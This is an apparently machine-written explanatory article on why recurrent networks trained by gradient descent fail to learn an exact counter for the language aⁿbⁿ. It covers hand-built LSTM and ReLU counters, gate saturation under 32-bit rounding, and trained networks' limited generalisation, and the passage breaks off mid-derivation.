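# Why networks trained by gradient descent miss the exact solution for aⁿbⁿ, and whether the training objective is at fault

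## The language aⁿbⁿ and what an exact solution is

### Formal languages and counters

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The set can be infinite, and a short rule usually defines it. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, along with the empty string if n may be 0. Researchers have trained neural networks on languages of this kind since about 1990. Because they know the full rule, they can say what a perfect learner would do with a string of any length, which nobody can do for English.

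A finite automaton, the simplest machine in formal language theory, has a fixed number of internal states. It changes state as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in. No finite automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ. If one with k states did, at least two of the k + 1 strings a, aa, aaa, ..., aᵏ⁺¹ would leave it in the same state. Call them aⁱ and aʲ, with i different from j. After reading i b's, the machine would have to give aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ the same verdict, although only aⁱbⁱ belongs to the language. Adding states only moves the failure to larger n. Such limits first mattered in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that no finite-state process can serve as a grammar of English, and that increasing the order of a statistical approximation does not bring it any closer to one.

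A finite-state machine can recognize aⁿbⁿ if it has a single counter. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, describe such a machine with three states. Each a adds 1 to the counter and each b subtracts 1. The first b moves the machine from its a state to its b state, and any a after that moves it permanently to a rejecting state. The machine accepts if it stops in the b state with the counter at 0. (To include the empty string, it can also accept in the starting state with the counter at 0.) These rules are the same for every n. On aabb the counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. It rejects aaba because the last a comes after a b. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, traces the same two strings through a similar machine.

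Dyck-1, the set of correctly nested strings of one kind of bracket, such as (())(), also needs one counter. An opening bracket adds 1, a closing bracket subtracts 1, and the count must never fall below 0 and must end at 0. With a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one, aⁿbⁿ consists of the Dyck-1 strings in which all the opening brackets come first, and the same argument shows that no finite automaton recognizes Dyck-1. Strings in aⁿbⁿ are more predictable, because the first b determines the rest of the string, whereas in Dyck-1 a new bracket may open at any point.

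### Recurrent networks and how they learn

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, give the plainest form in two equations:

hₜ = σ(U xₜ + R hₜ₋₁)

yₜ = softmax(V hₜ)

xₜ is the current symbol, written as a vector with a 1 in that symbol's position and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the hidden state. U, R and V are tables of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The function σ maps each component to a value between 0 and 1. The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, so yₜ gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The same weights apply at every step, so a network of fixed size defines an output for strings of every length. With numbers of limited precision, this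 plain form cannot keep an unbounded count, but some related networks can, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has a separate memory cell.

The usual task is next-symbol prediction. The network receives a string one symbol at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The marker # starts and ends every string, so a network recognizes a string as complete by putting its probability on #. Weiss and colleagues instead trained a classifier on strings labelled as inside or outside the language, and some earlier experimenters gave the network all the permitted next symbols at every step. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, prefer next-symbol prediction because it is more demanding. The network receives only correct strings and, at each step, only the symbol that actually came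 next.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that came next. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The loss on a symbol is 0 bits if the network gave it probability 1, 1 bit if the probability was one half, and infinite if the probability was 0. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

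Much of the dispute about aⁿbⁿ depends on distinguishing the training objective from the optimiser. The objective is the quantity that training tries to minimise, which is the loss on the training sample plus any penalty on the weights. The optimiser, such as gradient descent, is the procedure that searches for weights that give the objective a low value. If the exact network has the lowest value and training misses it, a better optimiser would help. But if some inexact network has a lower value than the exact one, a better optimiser would only find the inexact one more reliably. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, name the architecture as another possible cause, since there may be no setting of the weights that solves the task.

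### The data and the best possible loss

Most of the recent experiments draw their strings from a small random grammar. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning Using Minimum Description Length*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) start with the empty string. At each step they either insert another ab in the middle, with probability 0.7, or stop, with probability 0.3. The probability of a given n is therefore 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ. Just over half of the strings are either empty or ab, the mean of n is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, and n exceeds 21 in about one string in 2,560. In one of their training sets, which had 950 strings, the largest n was 21.

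The grammar fixes the true probability of every next symbol:

| Last symbol read | Next is a | Next is b | Next is # (end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| # (start) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| b, with fewer b's than a's so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, with as many b's as a's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network can fill in the rows for # and a from the last symbol alone. It has to count only to predict whether another b or the end of the string comes next.

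From the table follows the lowest loss that any network can reach on average. A string with n pairs contains n decisions to go on and one decision to stop, and everything after the first b is certain. A network that gives the true probabilities therefore pays

n × log₂(1/0.7) + log₂(1/0.3) = 0.515n + 1.737 bits

for the string, and with a mean n of 2.33 this comes to 2.94 bits. One can reach the same figure through the single decision. Each decision costs on average

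0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.8813 bits,

and a string takes 1/0.3 = 3.33 decisions on average, so the optimum is 0.8813/0.3 = 2.94 bits a string. Any other set of probabilities costs more on average over the grammar, although on one particular finite sample a network may happen to score lower. For comparison, the best predictor that looks only at the last symbol must treat every b alike. It gives the end symbol probability 0.3 after each of them, and pays 4.99 bits a string. The count is worth the difference, about 2.06 bits.

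Papers report this optimum in different forms. Abudy and colleagues start n at 1, so the first symbol is always a, but the number of decisions is unchanged and they also get 2.94 bits. Lan and colleagues (2024) averaged over prediction steps, and the size of their figures suggests that they used natural logarithms. An average string has 2 × 2.33 + 1 = 5.67 predictions, so 2.94 bits per string becomes 0.359 per step in those units. The network whose weights they set by hand scored 0.358 on their training sample, which matches to within sampling variation.

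The hand-built network is not perfectly exact, because a softmax can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. Wherever the table has a zero, the network gives a probability of at most about 0.00006. This error does not grow with n, and the network counts as exact here.

### Three standards of success

Papers on aⁿbⁿ often report that a network "learned" the language, and they mean rather different things by it.

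The weakest standard requires only that the network give its highest probability to the correct symbol. During the a's, the next symbol could be either a or b, so experimenters score only the steps where the next symbol is predictable. Joulin and Mikolov scored their networks this way. The share of predictable steps that a network gets right is usually called deterministic accuracy. In aⁿbⁿ, the n predictable steps come after the first b and consist of the remaining n − 1 b's and the end symbol.

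High values of this measure can mean very little. Take a network that always predicts b and never the end symbol, and test it on all strings with n from 1 to 1,500, the test set that Lan and colleagues used in 2024. The strings contain 1 + 2 + … + 1,500 = 1,125,750 predictable steps. The network gets one step wrong in each string, 1,500 in total, and its accuracy is

1 − 1,500/1,125,750 = 1 − 2/1,501 = 99.87%.

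It has no counter and gets no string right. Testing on longer strings makes the score more misleading, because the score for strings up to N is 1 − 2/(N + 1), which approaches 100% as N grows.

Lan and colleagues warned of this degenerate network in their 2023 benchmark, and their results support the warning. The benchmark gives a network an index of 10 if it learns from 100 strings and then passes a test on the next 10,000. With 0.5% of steps allowed to be wrong, an LSTM reached an index of 10 on aⁿbⁿ. Without that allowance, its index dropped below 1, the lowest result they report. The always-b network would also have passed the lenient test, since it makes only 10,000 errors in about 50 million steps. The LSTM may have learned more than the always-b network, but the lenient score cannot show whether it did. The remedy is to count a string as correct only if every predictable step in it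 is right, as Joulin and Mikolov did in 2015.

Even a perfect score of that kind does not show whether the network's predictions during the a's are correct. Abudy and colleagues also require the network's whole distribution to match the grammar's at every step. Suppose a network counts perfectly but, during the a's, assigns probability 0.9 to another a and 0.1 to stopping. Its deterministic accuracy is 100% at every length, but its loss is 3.68 bits per string, against an optimum of 2.94, because its probabilities imply the wrong distribution of string lengths. Abudy and colleagues therefore judge networks by how close their cross-entropy on test strings comes to the optimum, rather than by accuracy.

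Cross-entropy can also hide errors, though, if one weights the test strings by their true probabilities. Strings with n above 100 together make up less than one part in 10¹⁵ of what the grammar produces, so a network can match 2.94 bits to many decimal places and still be wrong on every one of them.

The strictest standard is correctness for every n, which no finite test can establish. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own benchmark. One small network in it made no errors at any length up to n = 35,000, where they stopped because the runs took too long, and they still did not claim a proof. A proof has to work from the network's weights and show that if the count is right before a step, it is also right after it. From here on, an exact solution means one that gives the true next-symbol probabilities at every step, for every n.

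### The puzzle

Some recurrent networks can express this solution. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2018 how an LSTM can hold an unbounded counter, and Lan and colleagues later set the weights of one by hand, with a hidden state of only three numbers. Networks trained by gradient descent instead learn something that works at and somewhat beyond the training lengths and then fails. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on strings up to n = 100 worked up to n = 256. The 2023 benchmark paper lists an LSTM from 2001 that was still correct at n = 1,000 after training up to n = 30, but an exact solution must work for every n. Limited numerical precision does not explain failures in the low hundreds, since the 32-bit numbers in common use can store far larger counts. The usual explanation is that the optimiser fell short, and that more data, more training steps or better settings would close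 the gap. Lan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the objective is at fault, because the standard objectives do not rank the exact network best and so even a perfect search would not select it.

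## Networks built by hand that count exactly

People have worked out by hand which weights make a recurrent network count, starting with the smallest possible one.

### One linear cell

The simplest recurrent network has a single hidden number h and no squashing function:

hₜ = W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + bias

The cell starts at h₀ = 0. With an alphabet of two brackets, W xₜ + bias takes only two values, α for an opening bracket and β for a closing one. The recurrent weight U multiplies the old value of h at every step. The cell accepts a string if h is exactly 0 at the end.

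El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, proved that such a cell accepts exactly the balanced strings if and only if U = 1 and α/β = −1. A string is balanced here if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, in any order, so )( is balanced even though it does not belong to Dyck-1.

One half of the proof is by induction. If U = 1 and β = −α, each opening bracket adds α to h and each closing bracket subtracts α, so h = (n − m)α after n opening and m closing brackets. This formula holds after the first symbol, and each later symbol preserves it. Since α is not 0, h is 0 exactly when n = m.

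For the other half, suppose that a cell accepts exactly the balanced strings. Six short strings then pin down its weights:

| String | h at the end | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ( | α | α ≠ 0 |
| ) | β | β ≠ 0 |
| | β + Uα | β = −Uα, so U ≠ 0 |
| (( | α + Uα | U ≠ −1 |
| (()) | β + Uβ + U²α + U³α | this sum is 0 |
|() | β + Uα + U²β + U³α | this sum is 0 |

Subtracting the last sum from the one above it and dividing by U gives (1 − U)(β − α) = 0, so either U = 1 or α = β. If α = β, then β = −Uα gives U = −1, which the string (( rules out. So U = 1 and β = −α.

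The proof doesn't need the string ()(), because the cell returns to 0 after the first pair and the second pair only repeats it. Substituting β = −Uα into the sum for (()) gives Uα(U² − 1) = 0, and since U is neither 0 nor −1, it must be 1. With letters for brackets, the five remaining strings are a, b, ab, aa and aabb. The same two conditions therefore apply to any linear cell that counts for aⁿbⁿ, and strings with n no greater than 2 are enough to establish them. This holds only if the test is for exactly 0. A classifier that also accepts values close to 0 will classify all five strings correctly with weights that are slightly off, and the cells that El-Naggar and colleagues trained came close to the conditions without meeting them.

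A single linear cell cannot recognise Dyck-1, or aⁿbⁿ, among all possible strings. Its final value, (n − m)α, does not depend on the order of the brackets, so it must either accept both () and )( or reject both. This matters less in next-symbol prediction, because the network reads only correct strings.

### A ReLU cell

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones alone:

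hₜ = max(0, W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + bias)

*Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* (El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for such a cell to count exactly: α = −β, α > 0 and U = 1. Here α must be positive because a cell with a negative α would still hold 0 after a single opening bracket and would accept it. Once the count is at 0, a further closing bracket leaves it there, so the cell accepts `())` after holding 1, 0 and 0. The three conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient for what the paper calls the semi-Dyck-1 language, which consists of Dyck-1 strings with any number of extra closing brackets inserted anywhere.

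The proof is harder than for the linear cell, because a final value of 0 now shows only that the sum inside the max was 0 or less. The string `(` requires α > 0, `)` requires β ≤ 0, and `((` requires U > −1. The cell must accept n opening brackets followed by n closing ones for every n, which requires αUⁿ + β ≤ 0. This rules out U > 1, since Uⁿ would then grow without limit. With one closing bracket fewer, h must stay above 0 for every n. If U were between −1 and 1, h would approach β/(1 − U) as n grew, which is negative if β is. (The published proof does not treat β = 0 separately, but in that case `()` would require U ≤ 0 and `(()` would require U > 0.) So U = 1. Then `()` requires α + β ≤ 0, while n opening and n − 1 closing brackets require nα + (n − 1)β > 0 for every n, which is possible only if α + β ≥ 0.

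This argument needs strings of every length, and so would any other proof. For example, a cell with U = 1, α = 1 and β = −1.01 accepts everything it should, because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. It correctly rejects n opening brackets followed by n − 1 closing ones up to n = 100, but at n = 101 its value is 101 − 100 × 1.01 = 0 and it wrongly accepts. With a smaller deviation in β, the first error occurs on a longer string, so for any finite set of strings there are inexact cells that classify all of them correctly.

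El-Naggar and colleagues also built the exact cell, with input weights 1 and −1, a bias of 0 and U = 1. It made no mistakes on any of their test sets, including one with a string of 1,000 opening brackets followed by 1,000 closing ones.

### The LSTM

The LSTM keeps its count in its memory cell c and passes a hidden state h to the output. Six equations define a step:

iₜ = σ(Wᵢ xₜ + Vᵢ hₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)

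fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

oₜ = σ(Wₒ xₜ + Vₒ hₜ₋₁ + bₒ)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The sign ⊙ means that two lists of numbers are multiplied component by component. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and tanh takes values between −1 and 1. The lists i, f and o are the input, forget and output gates. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory is kept at each step, the input gate sets how much of the proposed change g is added to it, and the output gate sets how much of the memory is passed to h.

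The fifth equation has the same form as the linear cell, with f in place of U and i × g in place of α and β. To count exactly, the LSTM therefore needs f = 1 and values of i × g that are equal and opposite on the two symbols. Weiss and colleagues pointed out that it can meet these conditions by driving its gates to their limits. With i = f = 1, the memory increases by 1 when g = +1 and decreases by 1 when g = −1. With i = 0 and f = 1 it keeps its value, and with i = f = 0 it returns to 0.

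### The hand-built LSTM and its trace on aabb

Lan and colleagues used this recipe to build a complete network for aⁿbⁿ with three numbers in its memory and three in its hidden state. Only 26 of its weights are nonzero. All the weights from the previous hidden state to the gates are zero, so only the memory carries information from one step to the next.

The symbols #, a and b occupy the three input positions in that order. The weights leading to g are 127 times the rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1). After the tanh, g is (1, 1, 0) when the network reads the start marker, (0, 0, 1) when it reads an a and (0, 0, −1) when it reads a b. Biases of 127 hold the input and forget gates open at every step, so c simply accumulates g. From the first step on,

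c = (1, 1, #a − #b)

where #a and #b are the numbers of a's and b's read so far.

The output gate indicates the phase of the string. Each of its components has a weight of 254 from one symbol and a bias of −127, so its total input is +127 if that symbol is the current one and −127 if not. The gate is therefore open only at the current symbol's position. After the start marker or an a, h contains a constant, tanh(1) = 0.762, in the first or second position. After a b, the third position contains tanh(#a − #b), which is 0 only if the counts match. The memory contains the two 1's so that the output gate has a constant to pass when the count is not needed.

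Lan and colleagues then worked backwards from the true probabilities to set the output layer. Softmax turns the logarithms of a set of probabilities back into those probabilities, so the output in each phase should be the logarithms of that phase's row in the table of true probabilities. Since log 0 is not finite, they first added 1/16,383 to every entry. There are four rows but only three hidden numbers, so they put the last row, for a b that completes the string, into the output bias. At that point h is all zeros, and the output equals the bias. They subtracted this bias from the other three rows, so that adding it back restores them, and divided by tanh(1) to cancel the 0.762.

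On the string aabb the network runs as follows, with its probabilities rounded to three places:

| Read | g | c | Output gate | h | Next is # | Next is a | Next is b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.762, 0, 0) | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| a | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.762, 0) | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| a | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.762, 0) | 0.000 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
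| b | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.762) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| b | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The trace uses n = 2, but the network works the same way for any n. If the third memory component equals #a − #b before the network reads a symbol, it also equals #a − #b afterward, and the output depends only on the current symbol and that component.

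Lan and colleagues describe h as having the same size in every phase, but after a b with two or more a's still unmatched, its third component is larger than 0.762. With two unmatched, it is tanh(2) = 0.964. The larger value makes the correct prediction more likely, raising the probability of another b from 0.9999 to 0.999995.

The softmax leaves a small probability on wrong symbols, so which language the network generates depends on how generation is defined. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) counts a string as generated if every symbol has at least a fixed threshold probability given the symbols before it. With a threshold of 0.01, the hand-built network generates exactly the strings of aⁿbⁿ, including the empty one.

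### Saturation and the constant 127

The sigmoid σ never quite reaches 1, and a gate slightly below 1 makes the count inexact. If the input and forget gates both receive x, they both equal σ(x). As the network reads more a's, the memory approaches σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)), which equals eˣ, so with x = 5 it can never hold more than about 148. The count goes wrong long before it reaches this limit. After n a's and n b's the memory should hold 0, but it holds roughly −n²e⁻ˣ as long as n is well below eˣ. With x = 10, where the gates equal 0.99995, the count is off by half a unit at about n = 105.

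By the same formula, the network with x = 127 has a ceiling of about 10⁵⁵ in exact arithmetic, so mathematically it is not an exact counter either, but rounding makes it one. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, and any number within half that gap of 1, or 2⁻²⁵, rounds to 1. Since σ(x) falls short of 1 by about e⁻ˣ, it rounds to 1 once x exceeds 25 × ln 2 = 17.3. A program that computes 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) step by step reaches 1 slightly sooner, at x = 16.6, because 1 + e⁻ˣ already rounds to 1. The tanh rounds to 1 from about x = 9. A gate is saturated when its output is 0 or 1 to within the machine's precision. Hewitt and colleagues assume the same effect in their proofs, with a cut-off beyond which σ equals exactly 0 or 1, and they note that standard software such as PyTorch behaves this way.

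Closing a gate completely takes a larger input than opening it completely, because 32-bit numbers lie much closer together near 0 than near 1. The smallest positive one is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and σ(−x) does not round to 0 until x is about 104. The constant 127 is large enough for this too, although the network does not need it to be. Only the output gate ever has to close, and a leftover of 10⁻¹⁴ there does no harm and cannot build up, because h does not feed back into the next step. By this arithmetic, 31 would have worked as well. Lan and colleagues say they chose 127 empirically, and preferred it to 128 because it is the largest whole number that fits in 7 bits. The size of the constant becomes important once the training objective penalizes large weights.

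Rounding also limits how high the network can count. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but adding 1 to that value leaves it unchanged. At n = 16,777,217, the hand-built network would not count the last a, so it would predict the end of the string one symbol too early.

### Which recurrent cells can count without bound

Weiss and colleagues compared four kinds of recurrent cell, assuming finite-precision numbers and one update per input symbol. They concluded that LSTM and ReLU cells can count without bound and that the other two cannot.

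To count both up and down, a ReLU network needs two hidden units, since their values cannot fall below 0. One counts the increments, the other counts the decrements, and the output compares them. The LSTM needs only one memory cell, because the cell's value has no upper or lower limit.

The Elman network, the plain form with a tanh around the whole update, is confined to values between −1 and 1. It can imitate a counter by taking very small steps near 0, where tanh is almost a straight line. Steps small enough for the training lengths leave this region on longer strings, and the count breaks down. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular simplification of the LSTM, fails for a related reason. Its update is

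hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ h̃ₜ

where h̃, the proposed new value, comes out of a tanh. A single gate z sets both shares, and they always add up to 1. The LSTM can keep all of the old value and add a full unit to it, but the GRU can only take a weighted average of the old value and the proposal, so h never leaves the range from −1 to 1. To count at all it must hold its gates at precise intermediate values, which are harder to find and keep than saturated ones.

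Weiss and colleagues showed that an Elman network cannot store its count in binary, with one hidden number per digit, if there are three or more digits and one symbol must add 1 while another subtracts 1. In such a counter, a positive hidden number stands for the digit 1 and a negative one for 0. From a count of 1, adding leads to 2 (010) and subtracting leads to 0 (000), so the adding symbol must push the middle digit higher than the subtracting symbol does. From a count of 3, adding leads to 4 (100) and subtracting leads to 2 (010), so the adding symbol must push the middle digit lower. But in an Elman network the difference between the two pushes is the same in every state, so it cannot be positive in one case and negative in the other.

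A network with truly fixed precision cannot count without bound. Hewitt and colleagues observe that a network with d hidden numbers of p bits each has at most 2^(pd) states, so it is a finite automaton and cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ. They interpret the result of Weiss and colleagues as one about precision that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, which is the precision needed to store the count. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) makes the same point about state space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, in which any fixed precision eventually leads to overflow or rounding on aⁿbⁿ. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces a number of contradictory results about recurrent networks to such unstated differences in the arithmetic, and lists Weiss and colleagues among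 those who did not specify the details of finite precision.

Despite this objection, the cells differ in how their number of usable states grows with the length of the string. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, define a saturated network as the limit reached by multiplying all the weights by an ever larger number, so that every gate becomes a step function. The memory of a saturated LSTM grows with the logarithm of the string's length, as a counter requires, while the memory of a saturated Elman network or GRU stays constant.

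The abilities a cell needs also depend on the task. Merrill and colleagues proved that a saturated quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), an LSTM-like cell whose gates depend only on the last few symbols, cannot recognise aⁿbⁿ when a single linear threshold reads its state, whereas a saturated LSTM can. Yet the gates in the hand-built network of Lan and colleagues depend on the current symbol alone. These gates are enough because the network predicts symbols in correct strings, where the count never falls below 0 and one threshold separates 0 from everything above it. A recogniser also has to reject strings with too many b's and strings such as abab.

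### From expressing a solution to learning it

An LSTM can solve aⁿbⁿ at n = 300, so if a trained one fails there, the objective or the optimiser may be at fault. A GRU's failure there is poor evidence against the objective, because the architecture alone may explain it. Weiss and colleagues left open how easily training finds a stable solution and keeps it.

Merrill and colleagues also conjectured that the ranking of saturated networks by what they can express holds for what ordinary, unsaturated networks learn in practice. Their experiments supported this at the training length of 64 symbols, where the LSTM learned to tell whether the numbers of a's and b's differed by less than five and a QRNN with a linear threshold did not. On longer strings the LSTM did only "fairly well", so the ranking predicts which cells can learn a counting task better than it predicts whether they count exactly.

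Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical, arguing in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* that "mere expressivity does not capture the essence of learning". Part of their case is that the count reaches the output only through a tanh, which flattens large values. Once successive hidden states differ by less than the output layer can resolve, the network can no longer use the count. In 32-bit arithmetic, counts of 10 and 1,000 produce the same hidden value. The hand-built network avoids this problem because it only has to distinguish 0 from 1 or more. Nothing inherent in training favours that arrangement over one that also reads larger counts.

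The exact solutions also differ in how much of the parameter space they fill. For the linear cell they form a line in the three-dimensional space of α, β and U, and a search that moves in small steps will almost surely end up near the line but not on it. In a 32-bit LSTM they fill a whole region, since any gate input above about 17 has the same effect as 127, and a saturated tanh makes the steps up and down equal without further adjustment. For this reason, Weiss and colleagues judged saturated counting "relatively easy to reach and maintain in practice". But gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to the slope of the sigmoid, which shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each unit of gate input, from 0.0066 at 5 to 0.000045 at 10 and 0.00000004 at 17.

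## What trained networks learn instead

Gradient descent finds counters, but they are slightly inexact. Weiss and colleagues plotted the ten memory cells of their trained LSTM on a string with n = 1,000 and found cells that clearly counted up during the a's and down during the b's, although the network misclassified the string. Studies differ widely in the length at which they report a failure, and some report none.

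### How far trained networks get

In 2001, Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an LSTM on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 30, and it reached n = 1,000, the furthest in the older literature. They used 16,000 training strings, according to the survey of earlier results in Lan and colleagues' 2023 benchmark. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) reports that they trained the network on values of n from 1 to some threshold until it converged, then tested it on larger values.

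In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same approach on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters. After training with n up to 10, their networks were correct up to n = 28 on average, and the best one up to 52. Training with n up to 40 was enough to reach n = 500, the largest value tested. They then replaced gradient descent with a Kalman filter, which also uses the network's derivatives but draws on everything the network has read so far, while gradient descent uses only the current slope. For networks trained with n up to 10, this raised the average from 28 to 434, and one run reached 10,000.

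Weiss and colleagues trained their LSTM, with n up to 100, until it classified a held-out set perfectly. They tested it in two ways. On 1,000 random strings, with a base length n between 0 and 200 and up to two symbols added to or removed from each half, it scored 100%. On longer strings it kept working up to n = 256, and beyond that it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. Anyone who had run only the first test would have reported a perfect learner. (Their GRU scored 87.0% on the random strings and accepted strings with one b too many from n = 39.)

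In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained ten LSTMs on 10,000 strings of balanced brackets (Dyck-1), each 2 to 50 brackets long, and tested them on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100. Nine of the ten made no errors and the tenth got one string wrong. They concluded that LSTMs can perform "unbounded dynamic counting", although the count never exceeds 50 in a balanced string of 100 brackets.

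*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) repeated this set-up with single-cell networks and found the same result up to length 100, where the worst of ten LSTMs scored 99.8%. When the same networks were tested on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets, no LSTM or GRU got any right, and one ReLU network got four. The benchmark's survey lists a ReLU network from this study as reaching length 1,000, but four correct strings out of 100 hardly support that.

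On these long strings, the LSTMs made their first wrong prediction at position 917 on average, and the GRUs at 473. The count in a Dyck-1 string rises and falls, and an error in it shows mainly where the true count returns to 0, so the LSTMs' average does not mean that they counted to 917.

In the 2023 benchmark, LSTMs barely got past their training lengths on aⁿbⁿ when every predictable step had to be right. An LSTM with an external stack did no better. Another network with an external memory, the Baby-NTM, learned from 1,000 strings and passed the test on the next 1,000. Lan and colleagues suggest that such networks may need far more data, like the amounts used in older studies. But with their grammar, the longest string in a sample grows only with the logarithm of the sample's size, so ten times as many strings raise the largest n by only about ln 10 / ln(1/0.7) ≈ 6.5.

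Measured in symbols, the results are easier to compare:

| Network | Language | Longest training string | Still correct at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Gers and Schmidhuber | aⁿbⁿ | 60 | 2,000 | 33 |
| LSTM, Gers and colleagues | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 30 | 84 on average | 2.8 |
| The same, longer training strings | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 120 | 1,500 (end of test) | at least 12.5 |
| The same, Kalman filter | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 30 | 1,302 on average | 43 |
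| LSTM, Weiss and colleagues | aⁿbⁿ | 200 | 512 | 2.6 |
| LSTM, Suzgun and colleagues | Dyck-1 | 50 | 100 (end of test) | at least 2 |
| LSTM, El-Naggar and colleagues | Dyck-1 | 50 | 100, but not 1,000 | 2 to 20 |

Suzgun et al. and El-Naggar et al. reach different conclusions, but their results agree where their tests overlap. The later study continued testing for another 900 symbols. Most of the LSTMs that were tested until they failed had reached two to three times their training length.

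The high ratios all come from Gers and his co-authors, and test length cannot explain them. Their LSTMs had peephole connections, which let the gates read the memory directly and, according to Weiss and colleagues, let a network compare counters stably. Their training sets also contained every length up to the threshold, whereas a random grammar produces mostly short strings. No study here varied these features one at a time. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no network trained through gradient descent that performs well on strings "orders of magnitudes longer" than those in training. The 2001 LSTM, with a ratio of 33, comes fairly close, and the best Kalman-filter run, with a ratio of 1,000, would count if the different optimiser is allowed.

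### The LSTM that fails at n = 73

For their 2024 paper Lan and colleagues searched much more widely than anyone before them. Every network in the search had the same architecture as their hand-built one. They varied

- the number of strings (four sizes from 500 to 10,000),
- the random seed (five),
- the weight penalty (none, or L1 or L2 at three strengths each),
- dropout, which switches off random units during training (four rates),
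- early stopping, which ends training once the loss on a held-out validation set stops improving (three rules), and
- the way of drawing the initial weights (two).

The selected network had the lowest validation loss among 3,360 configurations (4 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 3 × 2). It was trained on 950 strings with n up to 21, without a penalty or dropout, and training stopped after two rounds without improvement.

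This network is correct up to n = 72. The validation set consisted of the strings from n = 22 to n = 71, so the choice among the 3,360 runs favoured networks that work beyond the training lengths. But it gave little weight to strings much longer than those in training, because Lan and colleagues weighted each validation string by its probability under the grammar. Strings with n below 40 have 99.8% of the weight, and the string with n = 71 has about one forty-millionth of the weight of the one with n = 22. It may therefore be a coincidence that the network fails just past the end of the validation set.

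At n = 73, the trained network gives its highest probability to the end symbol after the 72nd b, when one b is still to come. It therefore accepts a⁷³b⁷². One of its three memory components behaves much like the hand-built counter, rising during the a's and falling during the b's, but it never reaches 73 and ends the string slightly below 0. Lan and colleagues could not tell what the other two components contribute, though they may partly correct the first. The network also has a smaller fault: its probabilities over the first few symbols differ from the grammar's. Lan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the short strings that dominate the sample.

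Its deterministic accuracy on all strings up to n = 1,500 is 77.3%, well below the 99.87% of the network that always predicts b.

### How a small leak grows

A linear cell shows how a count can hold for dozens of symbols and then fail. Let each a add 1 and each b subtract 1, and let the recurrent weight be U = 1 − δ, slightly less than the 1 that exact counting requires. After n a's the cell holds (1 − Uⁿ)/(1 − U), a little less than n. The n b's then shrink this value by the factor Uⁿ, and their own contribution comes to −(1 − Uⁿ)/(1 − U). What is left over at the end is

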